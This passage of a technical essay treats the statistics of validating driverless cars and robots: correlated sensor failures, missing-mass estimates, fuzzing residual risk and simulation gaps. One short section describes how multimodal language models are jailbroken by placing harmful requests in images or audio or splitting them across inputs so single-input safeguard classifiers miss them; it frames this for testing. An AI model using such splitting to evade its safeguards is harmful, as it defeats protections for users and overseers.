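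Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much this would save for a driverless car, using deaths on German roads as the standard. On their most favourable assumptions, testing the whole perception system would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than a trillion euros. Two independent subsystems would need only 52 million frames, costing about 40 million euros at the same price per frame. But if the correlation between the subsystems' failures were just 0.01, they would need 37 billion frames, costing about 29 billion euros.

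Proving that the correlation is so low is difficult. If neither sensor misses anything in 3,700 tests, the results give no evidence about whether their misses would coincide. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about 2.7/L tests, where L is the target for the joint miss rate. For a target of 1 in a million, that is 2.7 million tests, almost as many as testing the two sensors together from the start would take. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise found that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments could not justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

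Knowing a common cause in advance reduces the testing needed. In the fog example, fog occurs in 1% of scenarios, so to keep its contribution to the joint miss rate below 1 in a million, both sensors must miss together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 foggy scenarios. A tester can show this with 30,000 foggy scenarios in which every sensor's data include both the pedestrian and the fog. But these tests provide no evidence about a common cause that nobody has thought of.

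### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed having several teams each write a version of a critical program, then choosing the answer by a vote among the versions. The calculated benefit depended on separate programmers making unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before joining the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had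 already undergone several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

Some pairs of programs were far worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on an average of 0.3 inputs. The Irvine program would therefore have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one. Many other pairs never failed together, but knowing where the programmers studied would not have helped anyone tell the good pairs from the bad ones.

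The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. The same could apply to sensors, since a distant pedestrian partly hidden by a parked van is difficult for both a camera and a lidar.

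The experiment used small programs that students wrote for a single task, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. They concluded that multiple versions may help less than they would if they failed independently, not that they are worthless. Proponents of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

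### Measured correlations between sensors

Two programs that follow the same specification have more in common than a camera and a lidar do, so the experiment may overstate the problem for sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that different sensors tend to make different kinds of mistake. In bad weather, a camera might miss a real object while a lidar mistakes particles in the air for an object, so the two sensors do not both miss the real one. If misses are nearly independent, developers can validate the system with much less data.

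The argument is plausible when bad weather only adds false lidar points. However, fog and snow also reduce the lidar's range, and both sensors miss a pedestrian beyond that range. Measurements are therefore needed to determine at what pedestrian distances and fog densities the argument holds.

Those measurements are difficult to make. Berk (2017) calculated that testing a system in which several sensors vote is feasible if their errors are only weakly dependent, but Berk (2018) listed measuring the dependence between different sensor technologies among the problems not fully solved. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried to estimate each sensor's reliability from Waymo data without a separate record of what was really there. Their estimates could come close to the right values but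 changed with the method's settings. Any approach that only compares sensors with each other also fails to detect errors they all share, such as when every sensor misses the same pedestrian.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between errors directly, though with small image classifiers instead of real sensors. When two networks classified the same images, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the network's design made almost no difference, while training the networks on different images lowered the correlation somewhat. Training them to avoid each other's errors lowered it further, but made them less accurate.

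Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a rough imitation of different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were still wrong at the same time on about 3% of the digits, while multiplying their separate error rates would predict about 0.1%.

These networks made mistakes on roughly 10% to 30% of images, so their correlations may not apply to rare misses by real sensors. If a correlation of 0.25 did hold for the camera and lidar that each miss 1 in 1,000, they would miss together about once in 4,000. That is lower than either sensor's own miss rate, but about 250 times the rate if their misses were independent.

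An independence claim therefore needs its own evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example of two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles. It states that only 2% are missed by both (15% × 15%), and it lists an analysis of test results showing independence as part of the evidence. If the cameras' misses had a correlation of 0.25, about 5% of vehicles would be missed by both. Darkness and glare are obvious common causes to test, since both cameras depend on light.

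A weak second sensor adds little, even if its errors are completely independent of the first sensor's. With independent errors, a radar that misses 78% of pedestrians would reduce a camera's miss rate only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,280.

### Language models that take images and sound

Many language models now accept pictures and speech as well as text, and safety tests using these inputs have found failures that text-only tests cannot reveal. A model that refuses a written request sometimes complies when the same words appear in a picture or a recording. Testers have also divided a harmful request between two inputs, for example by showing a picture of a weapon and asking in the text how to make the object shown. A safeguard classifier that checks only one of the inputs may miss the request, because each can appear harmless on its own.

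This may be partly because developers have done more safety training on text than on other inputs. Results also vary between models, and a developer can train the next version to resist a known trick, so a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

A camera and a lidar can each detect the same pedestrian alone, but when a harmful request is divided between text and an image, neither part is harmful by itself. A model can therefore pass every text test and every image test and still fail when the two are combined. To test for this, a tester can present each harmful request as text, as a picture, as speech and divided between them, and count the failures separately for each form.

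Multiplying miss rates is even less safe for safeguard classifiers than for sensors. Suppose one classifier screens the inputs and another screens the answers, and each misses 1 harmful request in 1,000. Once someone finds a request that gets past both, people will reuse it, and the joint miss rate for that request may be close to 100%.

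## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Testers can prepare for familiar causes of failure such as fog, snow and glare. Part of the remaining risk comes from conditions nobody has listed. No one can test for these by name, but an assessor can estimate how often they will occur. Suppose the assessor sorts every scenario in a sample of real driving into kinds, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right" or "pedestrian steps out from behind a van". The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that did not appear in the sample, which is also the chance that the next scenario will be of a new kind.

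### The Good-Turing estimate

The estimate comes from the kinds of scenario that appeared exactly once. If a scenario in the sample had arrived last, it would have been new only when no other scenario was of the same kind. If f₁ kinds appeared once among n scenarios, the share of scenarios that would have been new is f₁/n.

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it is still unseen after n independent scenarios is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Therefore

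expected missing mass after n scenarios = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

expected number of kinds seen once = Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second line by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 scenarios, which is almost the same as after n. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

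If 40 kinds of scenario each appear exactly once in 100,000 scenarios, the estimated chance that the next scenario is of a new kind is 40/100,000, or 1 in 2,500. At that rate, a car that meets one scenario a minute would come across a new kind about every 42 hours. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n for n scenarios, which is 1 in 100,000 here. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an estimator with less of this bias, but in a sample this large, chance variation matters more than the bias.

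### From new kinds to failures

The sum θ = Σ θ_i · Op_i also includes kinds of situation that nobody has seen. Their failure probabilities θ_i are unknown but cannot exceed 1, so together they add at most the missing mass to θ, and that much only if the system fails every time. If it fails in one new situation out of a hundred, a missing mass of 1 in 2,500 adds 1 in 250,000 to θ.

The assessor can add the missing mass to a limit that covers only the listed kinds. Suppose tests show that the listed kinds contribute at most 1 in 10,000 to θ. Adding a missing mass of 1 in 2,500 gives an overall limit on θ of about 1 in 2,000.

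The missing mass adds little when the system has driven the whole sample itself. If the car completed all 100,000 scenarios without a failure, the rule of three would already give an upper bound on θ of about 1 in 33,000, and that bound covers unseen kinds of scenario too. The missing mass is more useful when the scenarios come from recordings of human drivers, because the assessor can calculate it before the new car has driven.

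### A limit with 95% confidence

The true missing mass may be higher than the estimate of 1 in 2,500. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.618/n, whatever the probabilities of the kinds. The chance that the estimate is wrong by more than t is therefore at most 0.618/(n · t²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 100,000 gives t = 0.011. The upper limit on the missing mass is then 0.0004 + 0.011, or about 1 in 87, 29 times the estimate.

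More data tighten this limit slowly. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery, standard error bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Reducing the added 0.011 to 0.0004 would take about 77 million scenarios.

Splitting the sample gives a much better limit. The assessor lists the kinds found in the first 50,000 scenarios, fixes the list, and counts how many of the other 50,000 scenarios are of unlisted kinds. Each scenario in the second half is either of a listed kind or not, so the limits for ordinary failure counts apply. If 30 are of unlisted kinds, the 95% Poisson limit on the missing mass is 40.7/50,000, or about 1 in 1,200. The limit also holds for the full sample, since adding the second half's kinds to the list cannot increase the missing mass.

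### Few common hazards or many rare ones

A developer who repairs hazards wants to know how much risk remains, which depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose two hypothetical cars have the same failure probability but very different hazards, and each car fails whenever it meets one of its hazards. The developer drives a million scenarios and then repairs every hazard seen.

| | Ten common hazards | 100,000 rare hazards |
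|---|---|---|
| Probability of each hazard | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Failure probability before repair | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures in a million scenarios | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different hazards found | 10 | about 100 |
| Expected failure probability after repair | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 10,010 |
| Scenarios needed to halve the risk | 69,000 | 693 million |

The repairs almost eliminate the risk in the first car but remove only a thousandth of it in the second, even though the second developer repaired ten times as many hazards. The number of failures does not distinguish the two cars, but the number of hazards seen just once does. In the first car, each hazard appears about ten times and almost certainly none appears just once, so the estimated missing mass of hazards is zero. In the second, nearly all of the 100 hazards appear just once, so the estimate is 100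 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, which is almost exactly the risk that remains after the repairs.

Phil Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driverless cars may fail from a large number of causes that are each rare. Developers commonly drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. This works well while a few causes account for most failures. Once those are fixed, each repair may address a problem the fleet was unlikely to meet again, and the failure rate can level off before it is acceptably low. Koopman concluded that cars would have to cope with situations nobody had prepared them for, and detect when they were in one so that they could respond safely.

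How serious this is depends on how much each repair fixes. Suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 100 families of 1,000, and repairing one hazard repairs its whole family. A million scenarios would then reveal about 63 of the families, and the repairs would remove 63% of the risk instead of 0.1%. Retraining a detector on one strangely shaped vehicle may well help it with others, but like any repair, it may also introduce a new fault.

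### Estimates from software fuzzing

The largest body of evidence on such estimates comes from fuzzing, which feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to the software under test. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. A "species" in fuzzing is usually a path, the sequence of steps that the software takes for a given input. The chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new crash, provided the tester would notice the crash.

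In one example, a fuzzer tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, and found no crashes:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

Testers without this estimate tend to look at the time since the last new path appeared, which is a poor guide because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

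Böhme also estimated how many paths were still missing, using another formula from ecology:

total number of kinds ≈ kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the formula gives a total of about 6,370. By that estimate, 22% of the paths had not been found, but only 7 in a million inputs would follow one of them. The estimated total was too high, or at least far from stable. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the formula gave a total of 5,408.

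Counting pieces of code instead of whole paths can distort the estimate, because a single input usually runs many pieces. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100.

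They checked this correction on real software. After 24 hours of testing Freetype2, a library for displaying fonts, 425 pieces of code had each been reached in only one run, and 59 runs accounted for all of them. When the fuzzer did the same number of additional runs, 58 of them reached new code. The corrected estimate of 59 was therefore almost exactly right, while the uncorrected estimate of 425 was about seven times too high. Driving data need the same correction because one unusual drive can contain several new kinds of scenario.

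### Estimates from driving data

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divided 1,104 hours of simulated driving into 113,767 segments and sorted them into classes. In one version, 175 classes appeared. Fifteen of them held about 75% of the segments, and the other 160 shared the remaining 28,647. The most detailed version left 3,702 possible classes unseen, too many to examine one by one. We cannot tell from this count whether the unseen classes almost never occur or together make up several per cent of all traffic.

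Another approach is to estimate how large a data set must be to contain every kind of scenario above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the problem of collecting a full set of coupons when each packet holds one at random. For example, at most 10,000 kinds can each make up at least 1 in 10,000 scenarios. If each of these has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being missed, there is at least 95% confidence of seeing them all. By this simple calculation, that takes about 122,000 scenarios.

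The guarantee covers each kind separately and does not limit their combined probability. A million kinds with a probability of 1 in 10 million each would together make up a tenth of all driving. Nearly all of them would be missing from the 122,000 scenarios, but the data set would still be complete by this definition. When the tail is long, an assessor also needs to know the missing mass.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

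ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer tests the known hazardous scenarios directly, but must show by other means that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

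The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a crash rate no higher than that of human drivers, and derives a validation target from it. The target might be a distance to drive without dangerous behaviour, which the developer can work out using the calculations for failure-free tests. The standard does not set one distance for every system. Evidence can come from long road tests, randomly chosen scenarios and simulation. The developer also has to keep watching for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

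*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) lists field experience, collections of known scenarios and accident records as sources for planning tests. It also mentions searching for unknown scenarios by varying scenario parameters randomly or systematically. Varying speed, distance and clothing can reveal a dangerous combination of the three, but it cannot produce a mattress lying in the road if no parameter describes objects in the road.

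The developer also needs to know how often hazardous scenarios occur and whether they tend to coincide with the conditions that cause failures. For example, the sun may be low when children walk to school. Some of this data, such as records of drivers unexpectedly taking over, can come only from customers' cars.

In the standard's terms, the missing mass is the total probability of the unknown hazardous and unknown harmless groups. It is therefore an upper limit on the probability of the unknown hazardous group, and it could support the developer's argument if the observations and the list of kinds are sound.

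### Who decides what counts as a kind

An assessor can make the missing mass almost any size by changing what counts as a kind of scenario. If all 100,000 scenarios count as "driving", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If the assessor records every position to the nearest inch, every scenario is unique and the estimate is 100%.

Real data show the same effect. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from wearable sensors during activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each step, a larger share of the same data fell into kinds with too few examples.

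With a still finer division, about 95% of another set of sensor recordings fell into kinds with fewer than five examples, as did 95% of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. The agreement more likely reflects how finely they divided the data, since a fine enough division would bring any data set to 95%. They also calculated the shares from observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero, so they did not use the Good-Turing estimate for unseen kinds, which is what it was designed for.

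The system should behave similarly within each kind, as with the classes in directed testing. Broader kinds reduce the missing mass, but failures can go unnoticed inside a kind that the sample seems to cover. The assessor should define the kinds before looking at the data, for the same reason that the number of tests has to be fixed in advance.

### Where the observations come from

The estimate applies only to the source of the sample. A fuzzer's results apply to the inputs it can generate, and simulated drives measure how often the simulator produces something new. An estimate from recordings of a dry city excludes the risk from snow, and it becomes outdated if traffic changes after the recordings are made.

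Forecasts can be too low when samples depend on earlier results. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and alter them further, which makes later discoveries more likely than past results suggest. In the libjpeg-turbo example, the share of program statements tested was 70.5% after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% after five more, but it reached 83.3%.

In 2018, Böhme considered the standard estimates good enough even for greybox fuzzers. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that they were substantially too low, and that a tester who relied on them might stop far too early. When Lee and Böhme tested two of the paper's proposed corrections, one still gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 in every program, and the other gave estimates that were far too high. A fleet operator that sends cars wherever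 they had trouble last week would have a similar problem, so the assessor needs a separate sample of ordinary use.

### New does not mean dangerous

Most new kinds of scenario, such as a car painted in an unusual pattern, are harmless. In four programs with real bugs, Lee and Böhme compared the estimated chance of something new with the measured chance of finding a new bug. The standard estimate was too high by an average of 124 to 3,557 times the measured chance, depending on the program. Their corrected estimate was still too high by 38 to 348 times the measured chance. Such an estimate is safe as an upper limit, but a developer who used it to decide when to stop testing could continue for far longer than necessary.

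One remedy is to count only hazardous kinds, much as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* counts only "interesting" items. If 3 of the 40 kinds seen once are hazardous, the estimated probability of meeting a new hazardous kind is 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. In the split sample, if 2 of the 30 scenarios not on the list are hazardous, the 95% limit is 6.30/50,000, or about 1 in 7,900.

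These lower figures are valid only if the assessor can recognise a hazard when it appears. A child running into the road is easy to recognise as a hazard, but an advertisement on the back of a bus that a detector mistakes for a pedestrian is much harder, because a human driver would see nothing unusual and the recording would look like ordinary traffic.

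## Counting simulated tests as evidence

A target failure probability of 1 in 10 million requires 30 million failure-free scenarios. A developer who cannot drive that many could run them in a simulator, but the resulting limit would apply only to the failure probability inside the simulator. The simulation gap is the difference between that probability and the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the real probability can be higher or lower. A simulator that is easier than the real world hides failures and creates false confidence. A harder one produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that the real car does not have.

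### What a simulator has to reproduce

A driving simulator has to generate the data that the car's sensors would record, move the car as its real brakes and tyres would, and make other road users behave as people do. An error in any of these can change a test result. The earlier pedestrian-braking example assumed that the car slowed by 22 feet per second every second, and it needed 66 feet to stop from 30 miles per hour. If the real car slowed by only 15 feet per second every second on a wet road, it would need about 87 feet. A simulator that still used 22 would record a pass for every pedestrian standing between 66 and 87 feet away, and the real car would hit them.

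*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) lists other reasons why the same command can move a real car and a simulated one differently, including the steering ratio and actuator delays. The computer also adds delays, which *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats as a separate kind of gap. That paper warns that racing systems can rank differently in simulation than on the track.

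*Physical AI* (2026) suggests a check for each kind of error. To test the dynamics, engineers send identical commands to the simulated and the real machine and compare how they move. To test the sensor data, they put both machines in the same state and compare what the sensors record. They also have to check the simulator's definition of success. For example, a simulator might count a robot as having inserted a part successfully because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. The behaviour of other road users is harder to check, since nobody can put a real pedestrian back in the same situation and see whether they make the same choice.

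Many tests mix real and simulated parts. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. For instance, a real car on an empty track can brake for a virtual pedestrian. That test measures the real braking distance, but it can't show whether the camera would have detected a real person. Ship simulators can also combine models from several suppliers who keep the internal workings secret, as in the study by Sitorus and colleagues.

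### Replayed, rendered and generated scenes

Simulators also differ in where the sensor data come from:

| Method | Source of the sensor data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | A recording of a real drive | The recording stays the same when the car acts differently |
| Rendered scene | A 3D model of the surroundings and a model of each sensor | Light, materials and sensor noise may be unrealistic |
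| Reconstructed scene | A 3D scene that software builds from a recording | Images break down far from the recorded route |
| Learned world model | A neural network that predicts the next sensor data from earlier data and the car's actions | The network may invent objects or movements |

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a learned world model for its driverless cars, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or request different weather in plain language. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes far from the original recording, though long simulations are harder to keep stable.

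The model can also generate events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo has the least real data to check these scenes against. The lidar points on a simulated elephant might be wrong even if the image is convincing. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

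*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around bends with simulations of the same drives in reconstructed scenes. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 both for how close the car came to another vehicle and for how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. However, the same driving software controlled the car in reality and in the simulator, so the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded route, where reconstruction works best. Testing a new version of the software that drives differently would be harder.

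*RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot control programs in a learned world model and used the language model GPT-4o to score the results. The ranking closely matched the one from real trials, and the comparison took only 100 hours of computing on one advanced chip. But a correct ranking doesn't show that the failure rates are correct. If three programs fail 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in reality but 1%, 2% and 3% of the time in simulation, the real and simulated rates correlate perfectly, even though every simulated rate is ten times too low.

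*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that realistic images are not enough for a world model used in testing, which must also follow the robot's commands faithfully and agree with real outcomes. Yet of 235 studies of the simulation gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measurements of more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that compares only simulated and real images cannot show whether their differences affect how often the car crashes.

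### Three sources of error

He and colleagues give a condition for using simulated tests to show that the real failure probability is below a target L:

observed failure rate + sampling error + system error + surroundings error < L

The sampling error is the difference between the observed failure rate and the rate that an unlimited number of runs in the same simulator would give. The system error is how much the failure probability would change if the real car replaced the simulated one in the simulated surroundings. The surroundings error is the further change if real surroundings then replaced the simulated ones. He and colleagues add the sizes of the errors, so an error that makes the simulator too harsh cannot cancel one that makes it too easy.

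More runs reduce only the sampling error. In this invented example, the observed rate is 100 failures per million scenarios, and the sampling error is the usual 95% margin. All figures after the first column are failures per million scenarios:

| Simulated scenarios | Observed rate | Sampling error | System error | Surroundings error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 62 | 50 | 200 | 412 |
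| 1 million | 100 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 370 |
| 100 million | 100 | 2 | 50 | 200 | 352 |

Running a thousand times as many scenarios lowers the total by only 15%, whereas halving the surroundings error would lower it by 24% with no extra runs.

In practice, nobody knows the last two errors exactly. He et al. suggest estimating the system error by comparing results from simulation and reality. For the surroundings error, they suggest estimating how much more or less often each scenario occurs in reality than in the simulator. They acknowledge that the second estimate is difficult because so many variables describe a scenario.

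In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that a model of a vision system's errors holds in a new environment. They measure how often a camera-based system misjudges its state in one environment, and put a range around each frequency. A verification program then calculates the highest failure probability possible within those ranges. Finally, they use data from a new environment to calculate the probability that its frequencies fall within the same ranges. The result might be a 97% probability that the system fails at most 5% of the time in the new environment. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and on a simulated car that must build momentum to climb a hill, both far simpler than driving on a city street.

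### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a direct check of a simulator. The assessor runs comparable scenarios on the road and in simulation, and calculates the probability that the two failure rates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Their example counts near misses as failures, sets the tolerance at 2 percentage points, and requires a probability of at least 95%:

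| Simulator | Road result | Simulated result | Difference | Probability that it is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 1.15 points | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 0.85 points | 91% |
| Improved | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | 0.5 points | 95% |

The probability in the first row comes from the standard errors of the two rates, which are 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator. The standard error of their difference is √(0.81² + 0.33²), or 0.88 points. A normal curve centred on 1.15 with that standard error has 83% of its area between −2 and 2, so the simulator fails the check.

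Nearly all of the improvement seen after doubling the number of simulated runs comes from the higher near-miss rate in the second batch. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%, and an unlimited number of runs would have raised it only to 85%. The improved simulator passes narrowly, and would have failed with 57 near misses instead of 58.

Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and find 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated rate. With the 2-point tolerance added, the real rate could be as high as about 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone already gave an upper limit of 5.0%, so the extra runs do not lower the upper limit on the real rate.

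The check is much weaker when failures are rare. If the real failure probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will contain no failures. A simulator in which the car could never fail would then match the road record and pass. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also 200 times the failure probability the assessor wants to estimate.

A tolerance relative to the failure rate would make more sense, but it needs far more road data. As in the RAND calculation, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, or about 960,000 road scenarios if 1 in 10,000 fails. A developer with that much road data could estimate the failure probability without a simulator.

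Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Failing the check is good evidence that the simulator is wrong or the road sample is unusual, but passing can mean that both understate the risk. The two failure rates can also match when the failures happen in different conditions, for example if the car fails at night on the road but in rain in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues therefore want assessors to consider how well the developer built and tested the simulator's physical models, and to repeat the comparison as real data arrive after release. They also suggest tolerating false alarms more readily than missed hazards.

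### Pairing real and simulated tests

An assessor can also run some of the simulated scenarios in reality, and so use the simulator without assuming that it is accurate. This is attractive in robotics, where researchers often run only 20 to 40 real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which one robot's success rate is 18 percentage points higher than another's after 20 trials each, but the chance that the first robot is actually worse is still more than one in ten.

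Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated tasks. The assessor chooses 100 other tasks at random and runs each both in simulation and in reality. The robot succeeds in 85 of them in simulation and 77 in reality, so the simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 from 90 gives an estimated real success rate of 82%. This is higher than the 77% in the real trials because the 100 tasks appear to have been harder than average. The robot's simulated success rate was 5 points lower on them than on the other 2,000.

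This method is called prediction-powered inference, and the correction of −8 points is its rectifier. A closely related method, control variates, lets the assessor give the simulator less weight:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the real and simulated results for the n paired scenarios, and G′ⱼ are the results of k further simulated scenarios. With β = 1 the formula gives the estimate of 82%, and with β = 0 it uses only the real results. A constant error in the simulator shifts both sums equally and cancels out, so the simulator can be wrong on average as long as it predicts which scenarios will turn out better or worse than others.

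According to Luo and colleagues, with the best choice of β the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

Var(F)/n is the variance of an average of n real tests alone, and ρ is now the correlation between real and simulated results on the same scenario. If simulated runs are unlimited, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and the number of real tests needed for the same precision falls to a share 1 − ρ²:

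| Correlation, ρ | Real tests needed, as a share of the number without a simulator |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Luo and colleagues applied this to NVIDIA's reconstructed scenes. At intersections, the correlation for distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and combining 138 paired drives with 781 further simulations reduced the variance by 82.9%. They calculate that matching this precision without the simulator would take 807 real drives. On bends, the variance for the same measurement fell by 69.5%.

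Badithela, Snyder and colleagues found smaller savings in a robot study, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each trial received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation alone, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have. For a general-purpose robot model with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%.

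The formula would suggest a saving of nearly half at a correlation of 0.72. Part of the difference probably arises because Badithela and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, calculating intervals that are valid for any number of tests. Control-variate intervals usually rely on a variance estimated from the same small sample, and that estimate may be too low. When Badithela and colleagues tried such intervals, using a second simulator in place of reality, adding simulated runs could produce narrower intervals that missed the true value more often.

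The number of useful simulated runs is also limited. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000, but the interval from their main method had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000. After that, nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the rectifier, and only more real tests or a better simulator could reduce it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes the same limit for its own robot tests.

To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs. For each real run, they also averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions, because small changes in position could alter the result. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. A developer could then extend a test after seeing the results and keep the stated confidence, which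 the fixed-length tests described earlier do not allow.

### When pairing gains nothing

Pairing saves no real tests if the simulator cannot predict which scenarios will go well. Badithela and colleagues found this when they restricted the general-purpose robot model to three of its starting positions. The robot did well from all three, and the simulator did not capture the small remaining differences in real performance, with a correlation of about −0.05 between simulated and real results. Even with many simulated runs, none of their methods did better than the real tests alone.

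They give a rule for deciding in advance: the differences between paired results must vary less than the real results do. Written out, the variance of the differences is

Var(F − G) = Var(F) + Var(G) − 2ρ · √(Var(F) · Var(G))

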